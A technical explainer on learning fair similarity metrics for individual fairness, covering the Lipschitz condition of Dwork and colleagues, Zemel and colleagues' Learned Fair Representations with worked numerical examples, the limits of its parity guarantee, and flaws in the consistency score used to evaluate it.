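# Learning a fair similarity metric from data: prototype-based representations and other substitutes for a hand-specified distance

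## Why individual fairness needs a distance between people

Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for a given task receive similar decisions. It applies to decisions about people, especially those that software makes or informs, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a university place. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) turned this principle into a mathematical condition that a computer can check and enforce. The condition needs a similarity metric, which is a function that gives the distance between any two people for one task. The distance is small when the decision-maker should treat them alike. The 2011 framework takes this function as given. Since 2013, researchers, including some who worked on that framework, have tried to learn the function from data instead.

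The simpler safeguard of hiding the protected attribute, a trait such as gender, race or age on which decisions should not depend unfairly, fails because other attributes can carry the same information. Dwork and colleagues call this problem redundant encoding. A lender that never sees an applicant's race may still see a postcode, which nearly reveals race in a segregated city. Redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because most residents are poor or people of colour, works this way. Months of browsing history reveal far more than a postcode.

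Ignoring the attribute can also cause a well-meaning decision-maker to make mistakes. Suppose that a minority steers its most talented students towards engineering, while the majority steers its own towards finance. A recruiter who looks for finance graduates and ignores group membership will pick the wrong people from the minority. To choose well, the recruiter needs to know about this difference and regard a minority engineering student as similar to a majority finance student. Cynthia Dwork, the computer scientist who led the work, told Quanta Magazine (*How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair*, 2016) that the "awareness" in the title refers to this kind of cross-cultural knowledge.

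### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork and colleagues describe a decision procedure as a mapping M, which assigns to each person x a probability distribution Mx over the possible outcomes. A bank with two outcomes, approval and refusal, might give one applicant an 80% chance of approval. The Lipschitz condition, the formal version of individual fairness, then requires for every pair of people x and y that

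D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

The right side is the similarity metric d, and D on the left measures how far apart the two people's chances are. D can be the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two people's probabilities of each outcome. With only two outcomes, it is the gap between their chances of approval.

Suppose the metric puts loan applicants Ana and Ben 0.10 apart, Ben and Carla 0.55 apart, and Ana and Carla 0.60 apart. If the bank approves Ana with probability 0.80, it must approve Ben with probability between 0.70 and 0.90. If Ben's probability is 0.75, Carla's must be at least 0.20. Approving Ana and refusing Ben with certainty would create a gap of 1, but the metric allows only 0.10. M assigns probabilities because a rule without chance can only produce gaps of 0 or 1, and with all three distances below 1, it would have to give all three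 applicants the same decision.

The condition limits how much treatment may differ but doesn't require it to differ, so a bank that refuses everybody satisfies it. It also doesn't specify who should get the better outcome. An advertiser who wants customers with poor credit and one who wants customers with good credit can both satisfy it under the same metric of creditworthiness.

Dwork and colleagues use the word "metric" somewhat loosely. Their distance function must never be negative, must be the same in both directions and must give zero between a person and themselves. It doesn't have to obey the triangle inequality, as a strict metric does, which requires that a detour through a third person is never shorter than the direct route. Their fairness condition generalizes differential privacy, an earlier invention of Dwork's, under which an analysis must give nearly the same results on two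 databases that differ in one person's data.

### Data owner and vendor

In this framework, a trusted data owner holds people's records, and an untrusted vendor wants to classify those people. *Approaches to Fair Classification* (2019), a lecture by Pitassi and Zemel, two of the 2011 authors, assumes that outsiders cannot even audit the vendor. The motivating case was a 2010 *Wall Street Journal* report on a tracking network called x+1, which sorted web visitors into 66 market segments by browsing history, location and shopping behaviour. Capital One used the segments to choose which credit card to show each visitor. One segment, "White Picket Fences", covered people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000.

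In this case the network is the data owner and Capital One is the vendor. Under Dwork and colleagues' proposal, the network would assign visitors to segments partly at random, with probabilities that satisfy the Lipschitz condition. If Capital One sees only the segment, nothing it does afterwards can break the guarantee, because further processing never increases the statistical distance between two people's outcomes.

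A loss function measures how bad it is for the vendor when person x receives outcome a. Among all the mappings that satisfy the Lipschitz condition, the data owner looks for the one that minimizes expected loss, or equivalently maximizes the vendor's utility. The expected loss and the constraints are both linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

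Suppose the bank expects to earn $300 on a loan to Ana and $100 on a loan to Ben, and to lose $200 on a loan to Carla. Without a fairness constraint, it would approve the first two, refuse Carla and expect $400. Under the distances above, its best option is to approve Ana for certain, Ben with probability 0.95 and Carla with probability 0.40, for an expected $315. Approving Ben with slightly less than certainty raises the expected profit because it lowers the minimum probability the bank must give Carla. If only the metric changes, so that all three applicants are at distance 0 from one another, they must have the same chance, and the bank does best to approve everyone and expect $200. If all three are at distance 1, the constraint has no effect and the bank refuses Carla. Her chance of a loan can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the metric, which the optimization takes as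 given.

### What the metric means for groups

Statistical parity, a more familiar standard, requires equal rates of each outcome in the protected group and the rest of the population. Under parity, a person's outcome gives no clue to their group, so redundant encodings can't be used to give the groups different outcome rates. Dwork and colleagues nonetheless judged parity insufficient, because a firm can satisfy it at the interview stage and still keep a minority out. The firm interviews the same share of minority and majority candidates but deliberately invites unqualified people from the minority. Those candidates fail, and the firm acquires a record that seems to justify turning their group away in future. The Lipschitz condition rules this out, provided the metric puts qualified candidates from the two groups close together.

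Individual fairness ensures parity between two groups only if the groups lie close together under the metric. The Earthmover distance measures how close they are. If each group is a pile of earth spread over the space of possible people, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels under the metric. Dwork and colleagues proved that the gap in outcome rates between the groups under any Lipschitz mapping is at most the Earthmover distance. When D is the statistical distance and no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest possible gap equals the Earthmover distance.

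Their example shows how large the gap can get. A minority makes up 10% of a population, and a metric that tracks credit scores splits everyone into two clusters, with a distance of 0 within each cluster and 1 between them. The low-score cluster contains 90% of the minority and an equal number of people from the majority, who make up 10% of the majority. Turning the minority's distribution into the majority's means moving 80% of it across a distance of 1, so the Earthmover distance is 0.8. A lender can therefore show its better loan only to the high-score cluster, reaching 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority, and still comply fully with individual fairness.

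Adding a parity requirement does not help much. The minority would need the same odds as the majority, and low-scoring members of the majority would need the same odds as minority members with similar scores, so the lender would have to treat nearly everyone identically, whatever its preferences. But if the disparity is left alone, a hostile lender could replace the weaker offer with an insulting one and drive away most of the minority while losing few majority customers.

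Dwork and colleagues proposed a compromise called "fair affirmative action", which imposes parity, keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group and relaxes it between groups. They also considered changing the metric to bring the groups closer together. One argument for affirmative action supports this change: measured achievement misses potential that unequal access to resources has left undeveloped, so the strongest members of the minority should count as similar to the strongest members of the majority, even where their raw scores differ. If the metric can be adjusted for this reason, choosing it is hard to separate from deciding how groups should fare.

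### Who was to supply the metric

In 2011, Dwork and colleagues expected a regulatory body to impose the metric or a civil rights organization to propose it. Ideally, the metric would reflect who is truly similar for the task. Failing that, it would express society's best current approximation, and it would be public so that people could dispute and refine it. They called justifying access to such a metric "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework.

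Dwork explained the difficulty to Quanta Magazine using the example of an admissions officer. Two applicants may have little in common and still be equally desirable as students, and the metric has to express how similar they are as a number. That number must also change with the task, since an advertiser may reasonably distinguish between two people when selling hair products but not when selling financial products. She doubted that humans could agree on who resembles whom, and said she had no idea how to get a good answer out of machine learning, although she had co-written an early attempt three years before. She recommended "sunshine", by which she meant publishing the metric, expecting it to be wrong at first, and letting people argue about it.

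The 2011 paper suggests some ways to build such a distance. Lenders already compare people by credit scores, and colleges by combinations of test scores and grades. AALIM, a decision-support project in cardiology, was matching patients with similar heart sounds, scans and reports to help physicians reach a diagnosis, although it did not yet produce the distance that the framework needs. Pitassi and Zemel add the risk scores of insurers and lenders, which are widely used but secret, and a measure of relative effort from the economist John Roemer. As Dwork described it to Quanta Magazine, Roemer would group students by their mothers' level of education and rank them within each group by hours of homework, because a student whose family has little education may never have seen anyone study for long.

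Dwork and colleagues thought that, where no suitable score exists, standard machine learning could supply much of the metric for pairs within the same group. Pairs from different groups may need human insight and knowledge of the field, because the same entry in a record can mean different things in different groups, as with engineering and finance. One procedure would be to learn a metric on the majority first, then use human judgement to match each member of the minority to a counterpart in the majority.

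They also imagined a panel of experts who can state the right distance for any pair of people but charge for each answer. A thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs, so asking about all of them is impractical. They left open how few answers would be enough to compute a metric that stays within a fixed factor of the experts' own for every pair. They noted that the problem becomes easier if a certain fraction of the distances can be arbitrarily wrong. However, the two people in each of those pairs may then lose their protection.

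### Mahalanobis distance

One way to get by with fewer answers is to assume in advance what form the metric takes. Several later methods assume a Mahalanobis distance. Treat each person's record as a list of numbers. The ordinary, or Euclidean, distance squares the difference in each attribute, adds up the squares and takes the root, so every attribute counts equally and on its own. A Mahalanobis distance puts a matrix M in the middle:

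d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ M (x − y)).

The diagonal entries of M weight single attributes, and the other entries weight combinations of them. Suppose a record contains income and debt in thousands of dollars. One applicant has an income of 60 and a debt of 20, and another has an income of 70 and a debt of 30. The Euclidean distance between them is about 14. If M has 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, the distance depends only on income minus debt, which is 40 for both applicants, so the distance between them is zero.

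Bellet, Habrard and Sebban (2013), in *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data*, explain that every Mahalanobis distance is a Euclidean distance after a linear transformation of the data. In the loan example, the transformation replaces two numbers with their difference. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis defined the distance more narrowly in 1936, with the matrix M coming from the correlations between the attributes. Metric learning allows any symmetric matrix that never makes a squared distance negative.

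With 20 attributes, M has 210 free entries, far fewer than the 499,500 distances among a thousand applicants, and the same matrix applies to new applicants. But a Mahalanobis distance cannot represent every pattern of similarity. Suppose the records have only two columns, group membership and field of study, and we want minority engineers at distance zero from majority financiers, and minority financiers at distance zero from majority engineers. Any Mahalanobis distance that does this also puts engineers and financiers of the same group at distance zero. To avoid this, someone would have to notice the problem and add a column for the combination of group and field.

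Learning M also requires someone to provide examples. Bellet and colleagues describe algorithms that fit M to pairs that should be close, pairs that should be far apart, or triplets in which one person should be closer to a second than to a third. These algorithms usually aim to improve a predictor, and the examples often come from past outcomes. Such examples are unsuitable for fairness because past outcomes may contain the bias at issue. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) call deriving a fairness metric from observed data, without further context, ill-posed, and they attribute the limited adoption of individual fairness to the lack of a metric. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) likewise describes specifying a meaningful basis for comparison as a recurring challenge.

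The complaint goes back to *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), written by a team that included three of the five people who proposed the original framework. They observed that the framework had to some extent reduced fair classification to finding a fair distance function, and that it had no procedure for people outside the set it started with. In response, they learned a restricted form of distance function, together with a transformed version of each person's record.

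## How Learned Fair Representations works

Learned Fair Representations (LFR) is the model that Zemel and colleagues proposed in 2013. It keeps the division between data owner and vendor, in which the data owner turns each record into a representation and the vendor makes decisions using only that representation. LFR uses past records to learn a formula for producing these representations, so the data owner can also apply it to people who arrive later. The paper won the 2023 Test of Time Award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

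In their slides for the award, Zemel and colleagues describe an earlier version with three functions: one encoded the record, one reconstructed it, and one predicted the person's group from the encoding. Training them against one another proved unstable. The published model uses a small set of prototypes, which are learned reference points in the space of records. The share of each group assigned to each prototype is an average, so the data owner can compute it directly and compare it across groups.

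### Prototypes and feature weights

If a record has 20 attributes, each prototype v_k is also a list of 20 numbers, much like the record of an imaginary applicant. The model doesn't place a person at one prototype outright. It gives each person x an assignment vector, the list of probabilities p_k(x) of landing on each of the K prototypes:

p_k(x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j)).

This formula is known as the softmax. Nearer prototypes get higher probabilities, and a prototype that is nearer by 1 gets about 2.7 times the probability. Zemel and colleagues begin with the Euclidean distance for d and then replace it with a weighted sum of squares:

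d(x, v_k) = Σ_i α_i (x_i − v_ki)².

The feature weights α_i set how much each attribute counts. The distance is a squared Mahalanobis distance whose matrix has these weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It can therefore make income count more than debt, but it can't depend only on income minus debt. The model computes it only between people and prototypes, never between two people.

An attribute's effect on prototype assignment depends on both its weight α_i and how much the prototypes differ on that attribute. An amount added to all of a person's distances cancels out in the softmax, so only the differences between distances matter. One extra unit of attribute i changes the log-odds of prototype k over prototype j by 2α_i(v_ki − v_ji). If all the prototypes have the same value for an attribute, it has no effect on anyone's assignment, however large its weight.

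### The three loss terms

Training minimizes a weighted sum of three terms:

L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y.

The parity term L_z compares the groups. For each prototype, it takes the average assignment probability in the protected group and in the rest, and adds up the absolute differences:

L_z = Σ_k |average of p_k in the protected group − average of p_k in the rest|.

The parity term is twice the statistical distance between the two groups' distributions over prototypes, so it is 0 when the distributions match and 2 when the groups share no prototypes.

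The reconstruction term L_x measures how much of the record survives. The model rebuilds each record as the average of the prototypes, weighted by the person's assignment probabilities, and L_x adds up the squared errors. The prediction term L_y measures how well the representation predicts a recorded outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid. Each prototype has a prediction value w_k between 0 and 1, and a person's predicted chance of the good outcome is

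ŷ = Σ_k p_k(x) w_k.

L_y is the usual log loss, which is small when the prediction ŷ is close to the true label and large when ŷ is close to the wrong one.

The model learns the prototypes, their prediction values and the feature weights. The full version has one set of feature weights for the protected group, α⁺, and another for everyone else, α⁻. With 20 attributes and 10 prototypes, that makes 200 prototype coordinates, 10 prediction values and 40 feature weights. A standard gradient-based optimizer adjusts all 250 numbers together, so the model learns the distance at the same time as the prototypes and the predictor. The prediction values stand in for the vendor during training, and a real vendor can discard them and fit its own rule.

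The data owner has to choose the protected attribute, the outcome, the number of prototypes and the three weights A_x, A_y and A_z. Zemel and colleagues fixed A_x at 0.01 and chose the other two by testing values between 0.1 and 10 on held-out data, along with 0 for A_z. The software toolkit AIF360, which includes a version of the model, defaults to five prototypes and weights of 50 for parity, 0.01 for reconstruction and 1 for prediction. These settings don't transfer easily between datasets because, in the published formulas, L_x and L_y are sums over people, while L_z never exceeds 2. With 10,000 people, predicting 0.5 for everyone adds about 6,900 to L_y, while the parity term can add at most 20 with A_z at 10, the highest value tested. Code that averages over people avoids this problem, but the data owner still has to choose how to trade off the terms.

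None of the three terms compares one person with another. Zemel and colleagues argue that using the same mapping for everyone in a group encourages individual fairness, because nearby records get similar representations. But α determines which records count as nearby, and α is learned by minimising the loss. L_y pushes α towards attributes that predict the recorded outcomes. If those outcomes are the decisions of loan officers who treated a group badly, L_y will push α towards attributes that reproduce that treatment, and only the parity term works against this.

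### An example with one feature

A made-up example shows how the terms affect the distance. Each record is a single number. The prototypes are at 0 and 1, with prediction values of 0.2 and 0.9. The protected group has one person, at 0.3, and the other group has one person, at 0.4. Both groups use the same weight α.

With α = 1, the first person's distances to the prototypes are 0.09 and 0.49. The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.40, so the prediction is 0.60 × 0.2 + 0.40 × 0.9, or about 0.48. The second person's probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, which gives a prediction of about 0.52. The two people differ by about 0.05 on each prototype, so L_z is about 0.10. Other weights give these results:

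| α | Prediction at 0.3 (protected) | Prediction at 0.4 (other) | L_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 5.3 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.005 |

L_z is twice as high at α = 10 as at α = 1, but it peaks near α = 5.3. It falls after that because both people are closer to the prototype at 0, and a very large weight assigns both of them to it almost with certainty. The parity term therefore pushes the weight down when it is below the peak and up when it is above. In both directions, L_z shrinks as the difference between the two people disappears from the representation.

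If the groups lie on opposite sides of the midpoint between the prototypes, L_z has no peak. With the second person at 0.6, it rises from 0.30 at α = 1 to 1.73 at α = 10 and continues towards 2. The feature is relevant if, for example, the person at 0.3 defaulted and the person at 0.6 repaid. In that case, with the same prototypes and prototype values, A_x = 0.01, A_y = 1 and A_z = 0.1, the total loss is 1.22 at α = 1 and 0.62 at α = 10, so the larger weight is better. If A_z is 1 instead, the total loss is 1.49 at α = 1 and 2.17 at α = 10, and ignoring the feature (α = 0) gives an even lower loss of 1.40.

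The parity term, L_z, doesn't include outcomes, so it pushes down the weight of any feature that separates the groups' average assignments, whether the feature is a proxy for race or a good measure of ability to repay. Only the prediction and reconstruction terms can counteract this effect on a relevant feature, and how well they do so depends on the weights the data owner chose for the three terms.

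### What individual fairness the model gives

Zemel and colleagues don't prove a Lipschitz condition for LFR, but one follows from the softmax in a few steps. Take two people, x and y, with the same feature weights, and suppose that their distances to every prototype differ by at most δ. Then each term exp(−d(x, v_k)) is at most e^δ times the corresponding term for y. The denominator of the softmax is a sum of such terms, so the denominator for x is at least e^(−δ) times the one for y. Dividing one by the other gives, for every prototype,

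p_k(x) ≤ e^(2δ) p_k(y),

and the same holds with x and y swapped.

Dwork and colleagues offer a second choice for D in the Lipschitz condition, besides the statistical distance: the logarithm of the largest ratio between two people's probabilities of the same outcome. With that choice, the result reads

D(Mx, My) ≤ 2 max_k |d(x, v_k) − d(y, v_k)|.

The right side counts as a similarity metric in the framework's sense, and it even obeys the triangle inequality.

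This guarantee is weak because the metric comes from the same optimization as the mapping. In the example with people at 0.3 and 0.4, δ is 0.13 when α = 1, so their probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.30. The largest actual factor is 1.12. When α = 10, δ is 1.3 and the bound rises to 13.5, while the actual factor is 6.6. The condition holds in both cases, but it would also hold for prototypes and weights picked at random, so satisfying it is no evidence that the model treats the right people alike.

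A regulator with an independent metric would need the right side of the inequality to stay below that metric for every pair of people. The loss doesn't refer to such a metric or bound α. The data owner could add a ceiling on each α_i. If all attributes and prototypes lie between 0 and 1, the right side is at most 4 Σ_i α_i |x_i − y_i|, so the ceilings would give a guarantee that people could read and dispute in advance. But setting them amounts to specifying a distance by hand, which learning was meant to avoid.

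### The exponential mechanism

LFR's softmax closely resembles a mapping in section 5 of the 2011 paper, where Dwork and colleagues use the exponential mechanism from differential privacy to map each person to a random stand-in from the population V. The probability that person x is mapped to person y is proportional to e^(−d(x, y)). LFR uses the same formula, with a few prototypes in place of the whole population.

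The general bound here is also e^(2d(x, y)). By the triangle inequality, the distances from x and y to any stand-in differ by at most d(x, y), which takes the place of δ. Dwork and colleagues state the bound without the 2, but that version can fail. Suppose 1,000 people share one location and one more person is at distance 1 from them. Each of the 1,000 gets that person as a stand-in with probability 0.00037, while that person gets themselves with probability 0.0027. The ratio is about 7.4, close to e² and well above e. In a blog post on the mechanism, Jinshuo (2020) gives McSherry and Talwar's original theorem with the factor of 2, and lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania halve the exponent to cancel it.

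In the exponential mechanism, a single externally supplied metric sets the probabilities and measures how far apart people are. LFR's weighted distance can't serve both purposes because a sum of squares doesn't obey the triangle inequality. With α = 1, the distance between the people at 0.3 and 0.4 is 0.01. Twice that distance is 0.02, but the logarithm of their largest probability ratio is 0.115. LFR therefore breaks the Lipschitz condition under its own learned distance, even with the extra factor of 2. It satisfies the condition only under the derived metric, which compares two people by their distances from the prototypes.

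Dwork and colleagues also proved that the stand-in is close to the original person on average, provided that the metric has a low doubling dimension (roughly, that any ball can be covered by a few balls of half its radius) and that people are not packed too closely together. LFR has no such theorem; its reconstruction term penalizes lost information on the training data, and how much information survives for other people has to be tested.

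### Separate weights for each group

So far both groups have shared one set of weights. Separate sets are useful because the same trait can mean different things in two groups, as with the engineers and financiers of the 2011 paper. Zemel and colleagues give a similar example, in which high grades in economics may predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sports may predict it better in another. Separate weights let economics count for more in the first group and sports in the second.

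Giving each group its own feature weights solves a problem that a single Mahalanobis distance could not, if the record has suitable columns. Suppose one column marks engineers and another marks financiers. The minority has a weight on the engineering column only, and the majority has a weight on the finance column only. One prototype is at 1 in both columns and another is at 0 in both. Minority engineers and majority financiers are then at distance zero from the first prototype, and everyone else is at distance zero from the second. This doesn't work with a single column that is 1 for engineers and 0 for financiers, because positive weights can change how much the column counts for a group but can't reverse its direction.

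The drawback is that two people with identical records can get different representations because they belong to different groups. In the earlier example with people at 0.3 and 0.4, if the protected group has a weight of 5 and the rest have a weight of 10, both people get a prediction of 0.28 and L_z is exactly zero. But a protected person at 0.4 would get 0.39, while anyone else with the same record would get 0.28. The Lipschitz bound above still applies within each group, but it doesn't protect people with the same record in different groups, because their distances to the prototypes can differ.

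Dwork and colleagues considered an argument for affirmative action that would justify that gap if a score of 0.4 reflects more ability in the protected group than in the other group. But the parity term favors the adjustment whether or not this is true, since it depends only on whether the group averages match. The prediction term does use evidence about what a score means in each group, but that evidence is past outcomes. The "fair affirmative action" of the 2011 paper also treats the groups separately, but it starts from a given metric and, unlike LFR, limits how much the mapping violates the Lipschitz condition between groups on average.

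Separate weights also require the data owner to know every new applicant's group, consistent with the "awareness" of the original framework. Someone whose group is unknown or recorded incorrectly gets the wrong distance.

### Whether any classifier becomes fair

Zemel and colleagues wrote that such a representation could "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier". Whether it can do this depends on what the vendor receives, even if fairness means only statistical parity.

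Suppose first that the data owner draws one prototype for each person, using the person's assignment probabilities, and passes on only that prototype's label. Whatever algorithm the vendor uses, its rule amounts to K approval probabilities, one for each label. The gap between the groups' approval rates is at most L_z/2. In the first example with α = 1, L_z/2 is about 0.049, so no rule could produce a larger gap. The model's own prediction values produce a gap of 0.034. The vendor's processing also preserves individual protection, as in the original framework. The claim holds in this case as long as L_z is small among the people to whom the vendor applies the rule.

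The data owner may instead pass on the whole assignment vector. Zemel and colleagues did this when they tested whether one representation could serve a second prediction task, training a linear predictor on the vectors. A linear predictor adds up the probabilities with fixed weights, so its average score in a group depends only on the group's average vector, and groups with equal average vectors get equal average scores. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing attributes from language models' internal representations, also proves the converse, that if every linear predictor has the same average output in all groups, then the groups' average representations are equal.

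The guarantee fails with a nonlinear rule. Suppose there are two prototypes, and everyone in one group has the vector (0.5, 0.5), while half of the other group has (1, 0) and half has (0, 1). Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so the parity term L_z is zero, even though each person's group can be determined from their vector. A vendor that approves only people whose larger probability is below 0.9 accepts the whole first group and nobody from the second.

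The model can produce such a pattern almost exactly. With prototypes at 0 and 1 and α = 10, people at 0.5 get (0.5, 0.5), and people at 0 or 1 get a probability above 0.9999 for the prototype at their position. A feature with the same average in both groups and a wider spread in one is enough to produce this pattern.

Approval rates can differ between groups even if the vendor isn't hostile and uses a simple model, because lenders usually turn a score into a decision with a cut-off, which is also nonlinear. If the score is the second entry of the vector and the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.6, it approves nobody from the first group and half of the second. If the cut-off is 0.5, it approves all of the first group and still half of the second. The groups have the same average score in both cases. Giving the vendor the reconstructed record instead of the vector doesn't prevent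 this, because the reconstruction is a linear function of the vector.

Zemel and colleagues argue that a small L_z leaves little information about group membership in the representation. Their argument is correct for Z, the prototype drawn for a person, but it doesn't apply to the vector of probabilities from which the data owner draws Z. Later work describes the same weakness in other representations. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that vendors may recover the protected attribute if their models are more powerful than those the data owner used to hide it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of shared medical-image data, notes that nonlinear predictors may recover an attribute even after its group averages have been made equal.

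Sampling a prototype restores the guarantee but loses detail. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015), which proposes a more flexible alternative, describes LFR's representations as essentially categorical, and sampling makes them fully so. For example, the average of prototypes at 0 and 1 perfectly reconstructs the record of a person at 0.5, who therefore adds nothing to L_x, but the vendor sees someone at 0 or someone at 1. Two people with the same record can also get different decisions by luck, which individual fairness allows as long as their chances are equal.

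The data owner must also draw only once per person and keep the result. A vendor that could request fresh draws would soon learn their probabilities. In the example with two prototypes, ten draws for a member of the second group always give the same label, while ten draws for a member of the first group all match only about once in 500 times.

Even then, the training data give only an estimate of L_z for future applicants. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, address this by limiting the encoder to a finite set of representations and using a sample to compute a high-probability upper bound on the group gap of any classifier. They exclude LFR because its mapping is probabilistic, although a vendor that sees only a sampled prototype also sees one of finitely many values. Their bound assumes that future applicants come from the same population as the sample. Lechner, Ben-David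 and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, reject the "any classification algorithm" claim because the mix of applicants changes from one bank branch or university course to the next.

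## What Learned Fair Representations achieved in tests

Zemel and colleagues tested LFR on three datasets. Each had a yes-or-no outcome to predict and a protected attribute that divided people into two groups.

| Dataset | People | Attributes | Outcome to predict | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 20 | Good or bad credit | Age |
| Adult income | 45,222 | 14 | Income above $50,000 a year | Gender |
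| Heritage Health | 147,473 | 1,157 | Any days in hospital that year | Age (over 65) |

The 1,157 attributes for Heritage Health are the features that the winning team used in a prize competition. The award slides of Zemel and colleagues give the number as 139.

The tests compared LFR with three other methods. Ordinary logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the attributes into a probability, was a baseline with no fairness goal. Regularized logistic regression adds a penalty that grows with the information the predictions carry about group membership. Fair Naive Bayes relabels the most promising refusals in the protected group as approvals in the training data until both groups have the same approval rate, then trains a classifier on the new labels.

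The accuracy score is one minus the average gap between the prediction for each person and that person's recorded outcome (0 or 1). Discrimination is the difference between the two groups' average predictions. Zemel and colleagues chose each method's settings on validation data twice, once to minimize discrimination and once to maximize accuracy minus discrimination.

"Learning Fair Representations" reported most results as bar charts. LFR reached very low discrimination with fairly high accuracy on all three datasets, whichever rule was used to choose the settings. Fair Naive Bayes did well on Adult but much worse on Health. Regularized logistic regression was steadier but did not match LFR overall.

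The charts leave out a useful comparison with a program that predicts a low income for everyone. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so this program has an accuracy of about 0.75 and no discrimination. No method can beat it under the first rule. Under the second, a method with an accuracy of 0.80 must have discrimination below 0.05 to beat it.

Learned Fair Representations gives few exact numbers, but one of them is its strongest result. On the Adult test data, the two groups' average probabilities of being assigned to any given prototype differed by at most 0.0027. With ten prototypes, the parity term L_z would be at most 0.027. A vendor that saw only the prototype drawn for each person could then create a gap of at most 1.35 percentage points between the groups' approval rates.

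Zemel and colleagues also tested whether a representation trained for one task could be used for another. They removed age from the Adult records, trained LFR to predict income with gender as the protected attribute, and then trained a linear predictor of age on the assignment vectors. Accuracy fell by less than 7% and discrimination by more than 97% compared with a linear predictor that used the records directly. For example, a gap of 0.20 between men and women would shrink to less than 0.006.

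Parity nearly guarantees the drop in discrimination because the new predictor was linear. The accuracy result was not guaranteed, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how well a predictor could do without the record. If the direct predictor scored 0.70 and a constant guess scored 0.66, a 7% loss would remove all the accuracy gained from using the record.

### Whether the learned distance was fair

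LFR learned separate feature weights for men and women on the Adult dataset. Zemel and colleagues ranked the features by the difference between the two weights, and "never married" came first, with a larger weight for women. They concluded that the model can adapt its distance when knowing a person's group is relevant to the decision.

The finding shows that the weights adapted, not that they became fairer. Marital status is one of the better predictors of income in this dataset, so the prediction term alone could explain the result, though the parity term may also have contributed. Neither term depends on whether an unmarried woman and a married woman are alike for the purpose of a decision.

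The learned distance would be unsuitable for some decisions, such as lending. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status, so a lender could hardly defend a distance that gives more weight to being unmarried when the applicant is a woman.

It is also unclear how much the "never married" weight mattered. If the prototypes all had the same value for that feature, the weight would have had no effect, and training would have left it at its starting value. A large difference between the groups' weights could then simply reflect different starting values. Ruling this out would require checking the prototypes as well as the weights.

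The 2013 experiments used only a consistency score to measure individual fairness. They did not collect people's judgements of who is similar. Comparing the learned distance with such judgements would give better evidence that the distance is fair.

### The consistency score

The score, yNN, compares each person's prediction with those of the k nearest neighbours in the original data. Zemel and colleagues printed it as

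yNN = 1 − (1/(Nk)) Σ_n |ŷ_n − Σ_{j∈kNN(x_n)} ŷ_j|,

where N is the number of people. The inner sum adds up the neighbours' predictions without dividing by k. If a model predicts 1 for everyone, each term is k − 1 and the score is 1/k, or 0.2 with five neighbours. If it predicts 0 for everyone, the score is 1. A lender could therefore raise its score from 0.2 to 1 by refusing everyone instead of approving everyone, although both policies treat all applicants alike.

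Later users corrected the formula in two ways. The documentation of the toolkit AIF360 first repeated the 2013 version, but a later release compares each prediction with the average of the neighbours' predictions. *iFair* (2018), which mentions "a minor bug in the formula", averages the gaps between a person's prediction and each neighbour's. The two corrections agree when all predictions are 0 or 1, but they can differ for probabilities. If a person has a prediction of 0.5, half the neighbours have 0 and half have 1, the AIF360 version gives an inconsistency of 0 and the *iFair* version gives 0.5.

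LFR had the highest consistency on all three datasets in the 2013 tests. Zemel and colleagues thought this was probably because the training objective rewards preserving information about each record. But if their code followed the printed formula, lower predictions could explain some of the lead.

Both corrected versions give a perfect score to any model that makes the same prediction for everyone. The Lipschitz condition has the same weakness. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) gives the example of a college admissions system that rejects every applicant, where those who could have succeeded at the college can rightly complain.

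A model can raise its consistency score without making constant predictions. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a prediction above 0.5, and its model has a consistency score (corrected yNN) of 0.80. If the model moves every prediction halfway towards 0.5, all the gaps between people halve. Consistency rises to 0.90 and the discrimination score halves, but the lender still approves the same people. Accuracy falls, for instance from 0.80 to 0.65. High consistency may therefore mean only that a model's predictions are close to 0.5, and readers can't tell from the charts whether this or similar treatment of similar people explains the score.

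#### The choice of neighbours

A more basic problem is that yNN needs a distance to find the neighbours. Zemel and colleagues found neighbours in the "input space" without arguing for any particular distance. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023), a survey, describes the score with Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in each attribute. *iFair* leaves out the protected attributes. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness with Cooperative Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses Gower similarity, which divides each numerical difference by the attribute's range, and gives every feature a weight of one.

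Even the choice of units can change who counts as a neighbour. Suppose one applicant is 30 and earns $60,000, a second is 50 and earns $62,000, and a third is 31 and earns $75,000. With income in thousands of dollars, the Euclidean distances from the first applicant to the other two are about 20 and 15, so the 31-year-old is nearer. Switching to dollars makes the 50-year-old nearer. Gower similarity avoids this problem, but a single billionaire in the data widens the income range so much that income differences among everyone else hardly count. It also always gives a difference in marital status as much weight as the difference between the highest and lowest incomes.

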